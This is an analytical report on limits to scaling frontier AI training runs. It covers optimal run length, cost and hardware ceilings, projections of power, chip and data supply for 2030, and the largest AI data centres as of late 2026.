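A developer could train for two years, but the run would achieve only 47% as much effective compute as an 8.7-month run that finished on the same day. A competitor who started more than a year later would end up with the better model. Under this formula, smaller departures from the 8.7-month optimum matter much less. Six-month and twelve-month runs both reach 94% of the maximum, and a three-month run reaches 67%.

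How long a training run should last depends on what the developer gains by waiting to start it. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 1.7, and budgets by 2.8.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware only | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
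| All three, if the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |
| All three, if it cannot | 6.5 months |

The 10.2-month case was added in May 2026. A developer that can add chips mid-run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, because it can spend next year's money when it arrives. With fixed algorithms, budget growth no longer affects the best run length, which returns to 3.6 years. But the developer usually chooses the training method at the start, so all the chips it adds later will run an ageing method, which again gives it a reason to wait.

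### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

The derivation assumes a fixed deadline, but developers often have none. Sevilla and colleagues answered that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will tend to come from the company whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not the company chose that length deliberately.

Another assumption is that the developer spends its whole budget on a cluster for one run, so the relevant cost is the up-front price. A developer who rents chips, or has profitable work for them afterwards, pays only the amortised cost, so it would do better to wait until shortly before the deadline and train briefly on a much larger cluster. Few developers can rent enough chips to do this for a record run. Where they can, the best length is shorter than 1/g, so the formula still works as an upper bound. Unpredictable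 progress also favours shorter runs, because a developer in the middle of a long run can't easily take advantage of a breakthrough.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written by a participant in a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch, tested the argument on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest bound, 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not seem to be making the trade-off that Sevilla and colleagues described. Their GPUs were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the speed they got per dollar, and longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones. Members of EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, said hardware progress was too irregular to plan around. New chips appear only every year or two, so waiting three months to start a run usually doesn't get a developer a better chip. The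 author was more than 95% confident that the formula did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, but still found its upper bounds plausible.

That verdict seems fair, though one of the tests is weaker than it appears. The author found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, and concluded that developers were not maximising it. But the formula predicts the same result for runs well below the best length, where compute rises almost in proportion to time. The old GPUs are a stronger objection. If a developer trains on chips it already owns, waiting improves only its algorithms. Even then, the bound changes little. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Epoch later estimated, the best length would be about 11 months.

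An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of around a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

### When run lengths stop growing

The limit mattered little in 2022 because frontier runs were still far below it, but they have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that the duration of frontier runs had grown 1.4 times a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also recalculated the limit using yearly improvement rates of 1.35 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms. The combined rate is about four times a year, which gives a limit of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). Epoch left out budget growth because it believed developers could, with some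 engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The later 10.2-month result shows that adding chips does not quite remove the effect of budgets once algorithms are improving too.

If the trend in duration continues, training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Part of that interval has already passed, but no public evidence shows a frontier run that long. The longest durations in the AI Index exceed 100 days, but the lack of disclosure by the largest developers also affects this figure.

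Epoch estimated that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The share since 2020 seems to be smaller. If the training compute of frontier language models grows 5 times a year and run duration grows 1.4 times a year, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers expanded their clusters faster.

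While runs are getting longer, a developer can use more chip-hours without buying a larger cluster, so the amortised cost can rise faster than the up-front price. If run lengths stop growing, all further growth in chip-hours has to come from larger clusters, and a developer would have to raise more capital in advance and find more power for each increase in compute.

### Two ceilings in one projection

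Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected training compute under simultaneous limits on spending and hardware. He started from GPT-4, at 2.1e25 FLOP and $50 million. Training compute for the largest models was doubling every 7 months and chips' price-performance every 2.1 years. Together, these rates implied that training costs doubled every 9.7 months, or grew by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year. Cottier and colleagues found the same rate by pricing each run, although both relied on Epoch's data.

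Scharre estimated that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Meta had invested $32 billion in 2022, and had spent $36 billion over four years on virtual-reality research that offered no immediate return. If costs continued on trend, a run using 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost about $10 billion in 2028, and a run in 2030 would cost $50 billion. Later runs would cost amounts that only governments had historically been able to pay.

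Scharre thought spending was unlikely to grow at full speed and then stop abruptly. In his main projection, the doubling time for costs lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a rate he called arbitrary. For hardware, he drew on a 2022 analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, which suggested that GPUs would stop improving sometime between 2027 and 2035, as transistors shrank to roughly the size of a silicon atom. He assumed progress would slow over those years, which gives about the same final result as a sudden stop in 2031. The table below shows his results and the growth rates calculated from them.

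| Year | Cost of the largest run | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $220 million | 1.8e26 FLOP | 9 times | |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | 2.6e27 FLOP | 100 times | 2.4 times |
| 2030 | $4.3 billion | 1.9e28 FLOP | 900 times | 1.9 times |
| 2033 | $12 billion | 8.1e28 FLOP | 4,000 times | 1.6 times |
| 2036 | $30 billion | 2.1e29 FLOP | 10,000 times | 1.4 times |

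In Scharre's projection, training compute passes his best-known figure, 1,000 times GPT-4's, in the early 2030s and keeps rising, but by then growth has slowed from 3.3 times a year to less than 2 times. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep doubling every 8.4 months, which would take effective compute to around a million times GPT-4's by about 2030.

Nearly all of the forecast slowdown before 2030 comes from the assumption about spending, which uses a figure of 1.5 months that Scharre chose for illustration. On the unconstrained trend, the largest run in 2030 would use 13,000 times GPT-4's compute, about 14 times as much as in the table. Lower spending accounts for a factor of about 12, and slower chip progress for only 1.2. Even in 2036, the hardware limit reduces compute by a factor of about six, compared with more than 250 for spending.

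So far the tapered path has been reasonably accurate. It implied that models above 1e26 FLOP would finish training in 2024, and Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to exceed that size. Grok 4's $490 million was above the path's figure of $280 million to $390 million, which depends on whether one counts from GPT-4's release or from the end of its training. By July 2026 the path had reached at least $500 million, and the known record had not risen much. However, a year or two of slow growth in public estimates is weak evidence for a lasting taper, because the companies most likely to set a new record have stopped disclosing the details.

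The predicted spending ceiling has proved less accurate. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by late 2026. Scharre did write that companies could go beyond tens of billions if their revenue from AI grew enough.

Earning that revenue could be difficult because cheaper hardware and better algorithms quickly reduce the cost of matching any given model. On the trends he used, a competitor could match a $10 billion model of 2028 for $160 million in 2031 and $10 million in 2033. The first developer would have about three years to earn back its money before a rival could offer the same abilities for under 2% of the training cost. A company might therefore be able to finance a $10 billion run and still decide that it wasn't worth it.

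Both of Scharre's ceilings depend on cost. If chips stop improving, each FLOP stops getting cheaper, but a developer with a larger budget can still buy more compute. His projection sets no limit on how many chips manufacturers can produce or how much power a site can draw. Cottier and colleagues had not modelled these limits either, but they found that the electrical capacity of the clusters used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year. Gemini Ultra's cluster, the largest in their data, needed about 35 MW. At that growth rate, the run using the most power would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in 2028.

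## 2024: how large a run power and chips could support by 2030

In August 2024, the largest AI data centre had 237 MW of power for its computing hardware, according to a later count by Epoch AI. A training run that drew a gigawatt would have needed about four such sites. That month, Epoch AI published an analysis of how large a run the power and chips available in 2030 could support if someone were willing to pay for it.

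Epoch estimated that power and chips could support a training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 had used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If training compute kept growing at 4.1 times a year for six more years, starting from Llama 3.1 405B, it would reach 1.8e29 FLOP, which is almost the same figure. Epoch therefore found no physical reason for the trend to break before 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second, while data and communication delays would probably allow larger runs. It did not predict that anyone would attempt such a run, because the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

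### From a national supply to one run

Epoch followed the same steps for power and for chips. It projected the total supply in 2030, took the share that one developer could devote to one run, and converted that share into FLOP:

largest run = supply in 2030 × share for one run × FLOP per second per unit of supply × duration

The power estimate measures supply in watts, and the chip estimate measures it in number of chips. The computing speed accounts for utilisation, and the training run could last two to nine months.

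Nobody knows these inputs for 2030, so Epoch gave each of them a low, a middle and a high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and simulated random combinations. It gave the growth rates of chips and power a correlation of 0.5, because anyone investing heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. It set a correlation of −0.7 between the length of runs and the pace of chip improvement, because slow progress makes longer runs worthwhile. The ranges it reported contain 80% of the simulated outcomes. Epoch said some of the inputs were guesses and intuitions, so the width of a range partly reflects how unsure the researchers felt.

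### Six gigawatts for one run

Epoch began by asking how much power a run on trend would need in 2030. It would be about 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW, but three changes would keep its power demand from growing as fast. The speed that GPUs deliver per watt had been rising by 28% a year, which gives a factor of about 4 over six years. Training in an 8-bit format would double it again. Runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and at that rate a 72-day run becomes a seven-month run by 2030, with three times as long to do the work. Multiplying 4, 2 and 3 gives 24, so:

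27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch rounded this to 6 GW. The last of the three factors, longer runs, is the most doubtful, because developers have reasons to stop lengthening their runs. A longer run spreads its energy use over more days but doesn't reduce the total. If the 2030 run still lasted 72 days, it would need 17 GW.

Six gigawatts is a little over 1% of average American power generation in 2023, so the country could spare it, but delivering it to a single customer would be difficult. All American data centres drew about 20 GW in 2024, mostly for purposes other than AI. Even the largest aluminium smelters, which are among the most electricity-intensive factories, use only about 1 GW.

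### What one campus could draw

A developer can get power for a single site from a neighbouring power station or from the local grid. In Pennsylvania, Amazon bought a campus with a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. But two utilities challenged the deal and tried to limit Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that it would avoid its share of grid costs. The United States has at least 27 power stations larger than 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts already commit much of their output. Epoch thought it unlikely that any existing or planned station could supply a neighbouring data centre with more than 3 GW by 2030.

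Epoch estimated that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW from the grid by 2030. It used Northern Virginia, the world's densest data centre region, as a guide. Nearly 300 data centres there had connections for 5 GW in total, and the utilities' plans implied around 10 GW by 2030. One campus was unlikely to draw as much as the whole region, so 10 GW looked like a ceiling. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus called Stargate that might need 5 GW by 2030.

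At the top of that range, 5 GW would run 2.9 million H100s at 1,700 watts each. Chips four times as efficient would bring that to about 12 million H100-equivalents, each doing 2e15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. With 40% utilisation and 300 days of training:

12 million × 2e15 × 0.40 × 26 million seconds ≈ 2.5e29 FLOP

Epoch estimated that a single campus could support a run of 2e29 FLOP, just enough to match the trend, but only with 5 GW of power and most of a year of training. In 100 days, the same campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP. Epoch's full range for a single campus was 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

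### What a network of sites could draw

A developer that links several sites can take power from several grids. To estimate how much, Epoch started from the capacity of all American data centres, which it put at about 40 GW in 2024. That is twice their average consumption, because data centres typically use about half of the power they have contracted for. Utilities and analysts forecast that capacity would grow by 10 to 30% a year. At 15%, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Data centres for other purposes, growing at 8%, would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.

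The AI figure is what remains after subtracting other data centres' capacity from the total, so small changes in the growth rates have large effects on it. If total capacity grew by 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 60 GW, and at 10% only 12 GW. The method also assumes that other data centres keep growing as planned and that AI takes what is left. Epoch acknowledged that a cloud company could instead give AI priority if it paid better.

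Epoch then estimated how much of the 30 GW a single training run could use. At the start of 2024 Google had the most AI chips, between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, so Epoch assumed that the leading company would hold about a third of the total. It also assumed that developers use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. If the 2030 run is four times as large as the 2029 run, serving the 2029 model takes one unit of compute for every four used in the new run, which leaves 80% for training. A third of 80% is about 26%, or about 8 GW of the 30 GW. With the uncertainties included, the range was 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP if the links between sites were fast enough.

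The 80% looks high. It leaves nothing for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In a later forecast, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describe AI power as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a single run got only a third of the leading company's power, the central estimate would fall from 8 GW to a little over 3 GW. A company could still move chips from other work to a large run for a few months, and Epoch had something like this in mind when it wrote that companies can "front-load" their capacity for training. But during those months, customers would have to accept slower service and researchers would have to run fewer experiments.

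### How many chips manufacturers could make

A run of 2e29 FLOP that lasts six months needs about 16 million H100-equivalents. In 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s. A developer with a quarter of those could have trained a model with 6e27 FLOP, about a thirtieth of 2e29.

Chip supply was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging rather than by silicon wafers, the discs on which TSMC prints its chips. One wafer yields about 28 H100s, so 2 million H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity in the relevant generation of technology. HBM is stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers had sold nearly all of their HBM up to 2026. Much of the recent growth in HBM output had come from converting lines that made ordinary memory, and each line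 can be converted only once. For packaging, TSMC needed complex equipment from many suppliers and staff trained to use it.

Packaging capacity and HBM production were nevertheless growing quickly. TSMC planned to add 60% to its packaging capacity each year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading HBM manufacturer, expected demand to grow by 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by 45%. Epoch projected that the number of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year. The computing power produced each year would then be 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's. One developer's share for training, calculated in the same way as for power, came to about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 to 400 million), enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP (range 1e29 to 5e30). If TSMC gave all its most advanced capacity to AI chips, the range would rise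 to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

Two later measurements suggest that the projection was sound and perhaps a little cautious. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in the upper half of the projected range. Manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. For 100 million H100-equivalents to be 26% of the world's stock in 2030, the stock would have to reach 385 million, which means roughly doubling each year from the 2025 level.

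A 26% share of the world's chips for one run is harder to accept. At the end of 2025, that would have been about 4 million H100-equivalents. The 13 large American sites that Epoch was tracking held 2.5 million in total, under several owners, and the largest site held about 470,000, or 3% of the world's chips. So the chip estimate, like the larger power estimate, depends on a developer linking many sites.

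### Why power came first

| Supply in 2030 | What one run could use | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power, network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |

The ranges overlap so much that any answer to whether power or chips would run out first is only a best guess. If one treats the network and chip ranges as independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, chips run out first in a little over a quarter of cases.

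The two central estimates are also hard to reconcile. Even at the efficiency expected for 2030, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 40 GW, five times the 8 GW that Epoch thought one developer could get. Companies would not keep buying chips they couldn't power, so either chip sales would fall short of the projection or buyers would get more power than utilities were forecasting. The correlation of 0.5 between the two growth rates only partly accounts for this.

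Epoch expected developers to reach the limit on power before the limit on chips, but it thought spending could raise the power limit further because power was easier to expand. Many companies can build power stations, and the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. New chip factories need a great deal of capital and highly specialised workers, and packaging lines were already used mainly for AI chips.

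### What new power would cost

The study estimates that paying for their own power stations would add about 20% to developers' hardware costs, based on a calculation for a single H100. The chip and its share of the data centre need 1.7 kilowatts. At $2,500 a kilowatt, a gas plant with carbon capture costs about $4,000 per chip to build. Over a nine-month run the chip uses 11,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,000 at Epoch's assumed price of 17 cents each, double the cost of generation. The total of $6,000 is a fifth of the chip's $30,000 price.

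This figure and the 40% that Epoch expected for 2030 are both on the high side. Nobody had yet used carbon capture on gas plants at scale, and without it the extra cost in 2024 would fall to about 8%, assuming the same markup on generation. A power station also keeps working for decades after the run. However, Epoch put the capital cost of solar power with batteries at more than $8,000 per kilowatt of steady output, which would come to nearly half the price of an H100. It also doubted that these prices would hold for an expansion of more than about 100 GW.

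The cost of leaving chips idle further strengthens the case for paying more to get power sooner. The H100s for a one-gigawatt site cost about $18 billion in 2024. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, they lose nearly $500 million in value every month. A gas plant for the whole site would cost $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion, as much as the chips would lose in two to five months idle. A developer with chips in storage should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity that arrives sooner.

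### Why a buyer with money can still wait

A willing buyer still has to wait in the grid operator's queue for a connection. Before connecting a new power station or a large new customer, the operator has to study how the flows on the surrounding lines will change and whether the lines need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the country has enough energy and that this backlog is the real constraint. The median wait for power stations joining the grid was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55. In 2024, projects with a combined capacity of 1,480 GW were in the queue, more than all existing American power stations together. Developers withdraw most applications, but the operator has to study them anyway.

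A new connection also needs transformers. Epoch assumed a wait of up to two years for them, and NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* put the wait at four or five years by 2026. The power station, the transmission line and often a gas pipeline also need permits. NextEra's chief executive named pipeline construction as a possible obstacle to relying on gas. Local opposition can stop any of these projects, and in June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed political opposition, permitting rules and grid capacity among the constraints that were tightening in the United States. In 2024 Google and Microsoft also had commitments to become carbon neutral by 2030, which made it harder for them to use gas without carbon capture, though Epoch suspected that they might not keep these commitments.

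Building a gas plant beside the data centre avoids the queue for a grid connection, but the developer has to get turbines first. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reported a backlog of several years for turbine orders. Epoch's figure of under two years for a gas plant covers only construction, so the total wait will be longer if the turbines take more than two years to arrive.

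The existing grid may have more spare capacity than these queues suggest. American power stations can produce about 1,200 GW but averaged 477 GW in 2023. Part of the difference is solar and wind capacity that cannot run on demand, and part is plant that operators keep for the hours of highest use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study which argued that the present system could already meet a very large amount of new data-centre demand. How much it can meet probably depends largely on whether data centres can cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. For a training run, that means pausing or slowing thousands of chips at once, which delays the run far less than waiting years for a new power line.

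### Later forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI and EPRI jointly forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. They divided the growth in training compute, a factor of 4 to 5 a year, by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year from then on, which raises the power required. They calculated that power would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from just over 100 MW for the largest runs at the time. The 2024 study's figure of 6 GW is towards the lower end of their range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projected 9 GW by extending the growth of the largest clusters, whose power needs had doubled every year.

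These three figures agree partly because they all extend similar trends. They are also forecasts of how much power developers will want. Epoch and EPRI did not model supply in detail and said it was uncertain whether so much power could be available by 2030. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still listed energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before then.

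Estimates of the total supply have risen by more. Epoch and EPRI thought the United States could plausibly have over 50 GW of AI capacity by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 study. In 2025, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, though as a large buyer of power it had an interest in persuading the government to plan for a high figure. A single run with a 26% share of 50 GW would use 13 GW.

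AI data centre capacity worldwide reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If half of that was in the United States, as the forecast with EPRI assumes, American capacity was about 15 GW, more than twice the figure on the 2024 study's growth path for that date. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI derives the total from chip sales, which would include chips not yet installed. It multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The EPRI forecast also started from an estimate of only 5 GW for the United States.

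In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch argued that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than almost everyone believed. The cost figures support their argument. When idle chips lose half a billion dollars a month, developers will pay for expensive generators and for sites close to gas pipelines, and the utilities' forecasts used in the 2024 study did not include customers like that. But we can't infer from developers' willingness to pay how quickly turbines and connections will arrive, so the argument is stronger for 2030 than for a run that has to start next year.

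### The largest sites in late 2026

The record power capacity for a single AI data center site has grown faster than the lower estimates in the 2024 study implied, doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (6 November 2026) listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, at 946 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2.

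| Site | Power for computing hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch infers these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first three could easily be wrong. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, which brings Colossus 2 to between 1.5 and 1.9 GW on the 2024 study's measure. The study's range for one campus in 2030 began at 1 GW, so at least one developer has passed the lower end about three years early.

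The efficiency assumption has held up fairly well too. Colossus 2 needs about 845 watts of hardware power for each H100-equivalent, whereas an H100 with its share of the server and network needed about 1,370. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.6 in a little over two years, slightly slower than the 28% a year Epoch assumed. Efficiency varies a good deal between sites. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, has 83% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 55% of its computing capacity.

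If SpaceXAI used the whole of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could train a model with about 1e28 FLOP, or 500 times the compute of GPT-4. But it shares the site. In June, Epoch AI also listed Anthropic and Cursor, which makes software for programmers, as users.

The sites now under construction are too small to sustain the recent pace of growth. If the record kept doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest site on Epoch's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, has a planned capacity of 2,263 MW. Companies could still start a larger site, since some sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch counts a planned site only once construction has begun.

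Companies also build less data centre capacity than they plan. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicted that companies would complete half of all proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those would reach their planned power, so customers would use about 25% of the total planned power. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because it counts a site that reaches most of its planned power as using none. Epoch's list should need a smaller discount, because it leaves out projects that exist only on paper.

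No site on that list approaches the 5 GW that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering for one campus in 2024. OpenAI later used the name Stargate for a $500 billion programme across seven American sites, which Epoch projected in April 2026 would together exceed 9 GW by 2029. The largest planned site, in New Mexico, would have 1.75 GW for its hardware. Epoch's researchers have sketched how a developer could train one model on 10 GW spread over a dozen sites, but they expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Unless construction of much larger campuses starts soon, a 6 GW run in 2030 will have to be split across at least two or three of the biggest sites.

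## 2024: how large a run data and communication delays would allow

Several sites can share a run only if they exchange results quickly enough. A run that needs gigawatts of power also needs far more data than any developer has disclosed using. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the data available by 2030 would support runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, and that communication delays would cap runs at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Power and chips appeared to be tighter constraints, and Epoch put the overall limit at 2e29 FLOP. But the data estimate depends on assumptions about reusing text and model design, and later research suggests that some of these were optimistic.

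### From web pages to FLOP

Under compute-optimal training, the amount of data sets the size of the run. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, contains about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates. That is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters in a run of 7.5e28 FLOP, which Epoch rounded to 8e28.

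The estimate of the web's size comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated). The paper estimates that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainties included, the median is 510 trillion and the 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because compute grows with the square of the data, this interval corresponds to training runs of 5e27 to 1.3e30 FLOP.

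Private messages and closed social media platforms would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use much of this text, because training on it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of it is low quality, and it belongs to several competing companies.

Text alone would not quite support the 2e29 FLOP training run that power and chips seemed to allow. Epoch expected the web to grow 50% by 2030, which would raise the limit to 1.7e29 FLOP. The limit would be half that at the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3.

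Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single run would use the whole stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. After allowing for filtering and repetition, they put the stock at the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, enough for a run of about 5e28 FLOP. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. If they used five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out a year earlier, with a run of only 6e27 FLOP.

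The forecast assumed that the largest datasets would grow 2.4 times a year, and so far they have kept up. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. By spring 2025 Meta had disclosed a dataset of 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and the Chinese model Qwen 3 had used 36 trillion, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. If the largest datasets grew from 40 trillion tokens at the forecast rate, they would reach 400 trillion in late 2027.

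### Filtering, reuse, images and video

Much of the web is spam or near-worthless text. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model much worse. Developers can partly make up for the loss by training on the good text several times. In Epoch's central estimate, filtering divides the stock by five and repetition multiplies it by five, so the 500 trillion tokens represent about 100 trillion good ones, each used five times.

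Images and video add to the stock, though their equivalent in text is uncertain. Epoch estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Its central guess, based on one of the most compact image encodings, was that each image or second of video was equivalent to 22 text tokens, but it considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. At 22 tokens, images and video together add 440 trillion tokens and raise the limit to 2.7e29 FLOP, about 3.5 times the figure for text alone. Epoch wrote of a tenfold increase, but that would require images and video each to add as many tokens as the whole indexed web. Audio would add at most 100 trillion tokens.

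The top of Epoch's range assumes favourable values for every factor. Two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video make six quadrillion, which might double by 2030. If filtering removes 80% and the model trains on the rest ten times, that is equivalent to more than 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for about 2e32 FLOP. The bottom of the range, 6e28 FLOP, corresponds to 450 trillion tokens.

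Even if developers can collect this much visual data, it may not substitute for text. Epoch found little research on whether training on images improves a model's language or reasoning. If it doesn't, a developer could still train a model to understand video, but the limit for a language model would stay close to the figure for text.

### How often a model can reuse its data

Epoch's factor of five for repetition is based on experiments from 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), those experiments found that using the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as using new text, further repeats helped until about the 16th, and the gains ended at 40.

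Newer experiments suggest fewer repetitions for large models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens and found that too many repetitions made them worse, because they began to memorise their training text instead of learning from it (overfitting). The 2023 formula could not show this because the researchers had left out most of the runs that overfitted. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) concludes that four repetitions are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should repeat their data less.

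If a 25-trillion-parameter model could use its text only twice, the limit for text would fall from 8e28 to about 1e28 FLOP. The figure of two uses is a long extrapolation from small models, and better training methods might recover some of the difference. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70% in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by using much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameter values small.

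A developer who runs short of text can also keep enlarging the model, so the data limit is less strict than the limits on power and chips. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of repeats, extra compute helps more when used to enlarge the model than to make another pass through the data. Epoch calculated from the Chinchilla results that developers could undertrain a model by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth of its normal rate. This estimate is probably too optimistic because the Chinchilla formula leaves out overfitting, as Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws*. Bryant's formula includes overfitting and assigns data a price. As that price rises, the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more repetition.

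### Sparse models need more data

The Chinchilla ratio applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Compute therefore depends on the number of active parameters, the ones that a token uses.

For a given amount of compute, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense model. *Slowdown After 2028* reports measurements from January 2025 in which a model with one in eight experts active needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. With one in 32 active, as in DeepSeek-V3, it needed about six times as many. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also found that models with more experts need larger datasets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts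 Transformers* (2026) suggests that data and active parameters still grow together, so compute still rises with the square of the data but starts from a lower level.

The table applies this to text from the indexed web, with 500 trillion effective tokens unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Largest run |
|---|---|
| Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter (Epoch's central estimate) | 8e28 FLOP |
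| Dense model, 40 tokens per parameter, as for Llama 3 | 4e28 FLOP |
| Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter, text used twice instead of five times | 1e28 FLOP |
| Sparse model, one in 8 experts active, 60 tokens per active parameter | 3e28 FLOP |
| Sparse model, one in 32 experts active, 120 tokens per active parameter | 1e28 FLOP |
| Sparse model, one in 32 experts active, 240 tokens per active parameter | 6e27 FLOP |

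Colossus 2 could already do about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, so under three of these six assumptions its owner could run out of web text before compute. Epoch knew that sparsity might lower its limit by a factor of ten or more, but ignored this because researchers understood sparse models poorly at the time.

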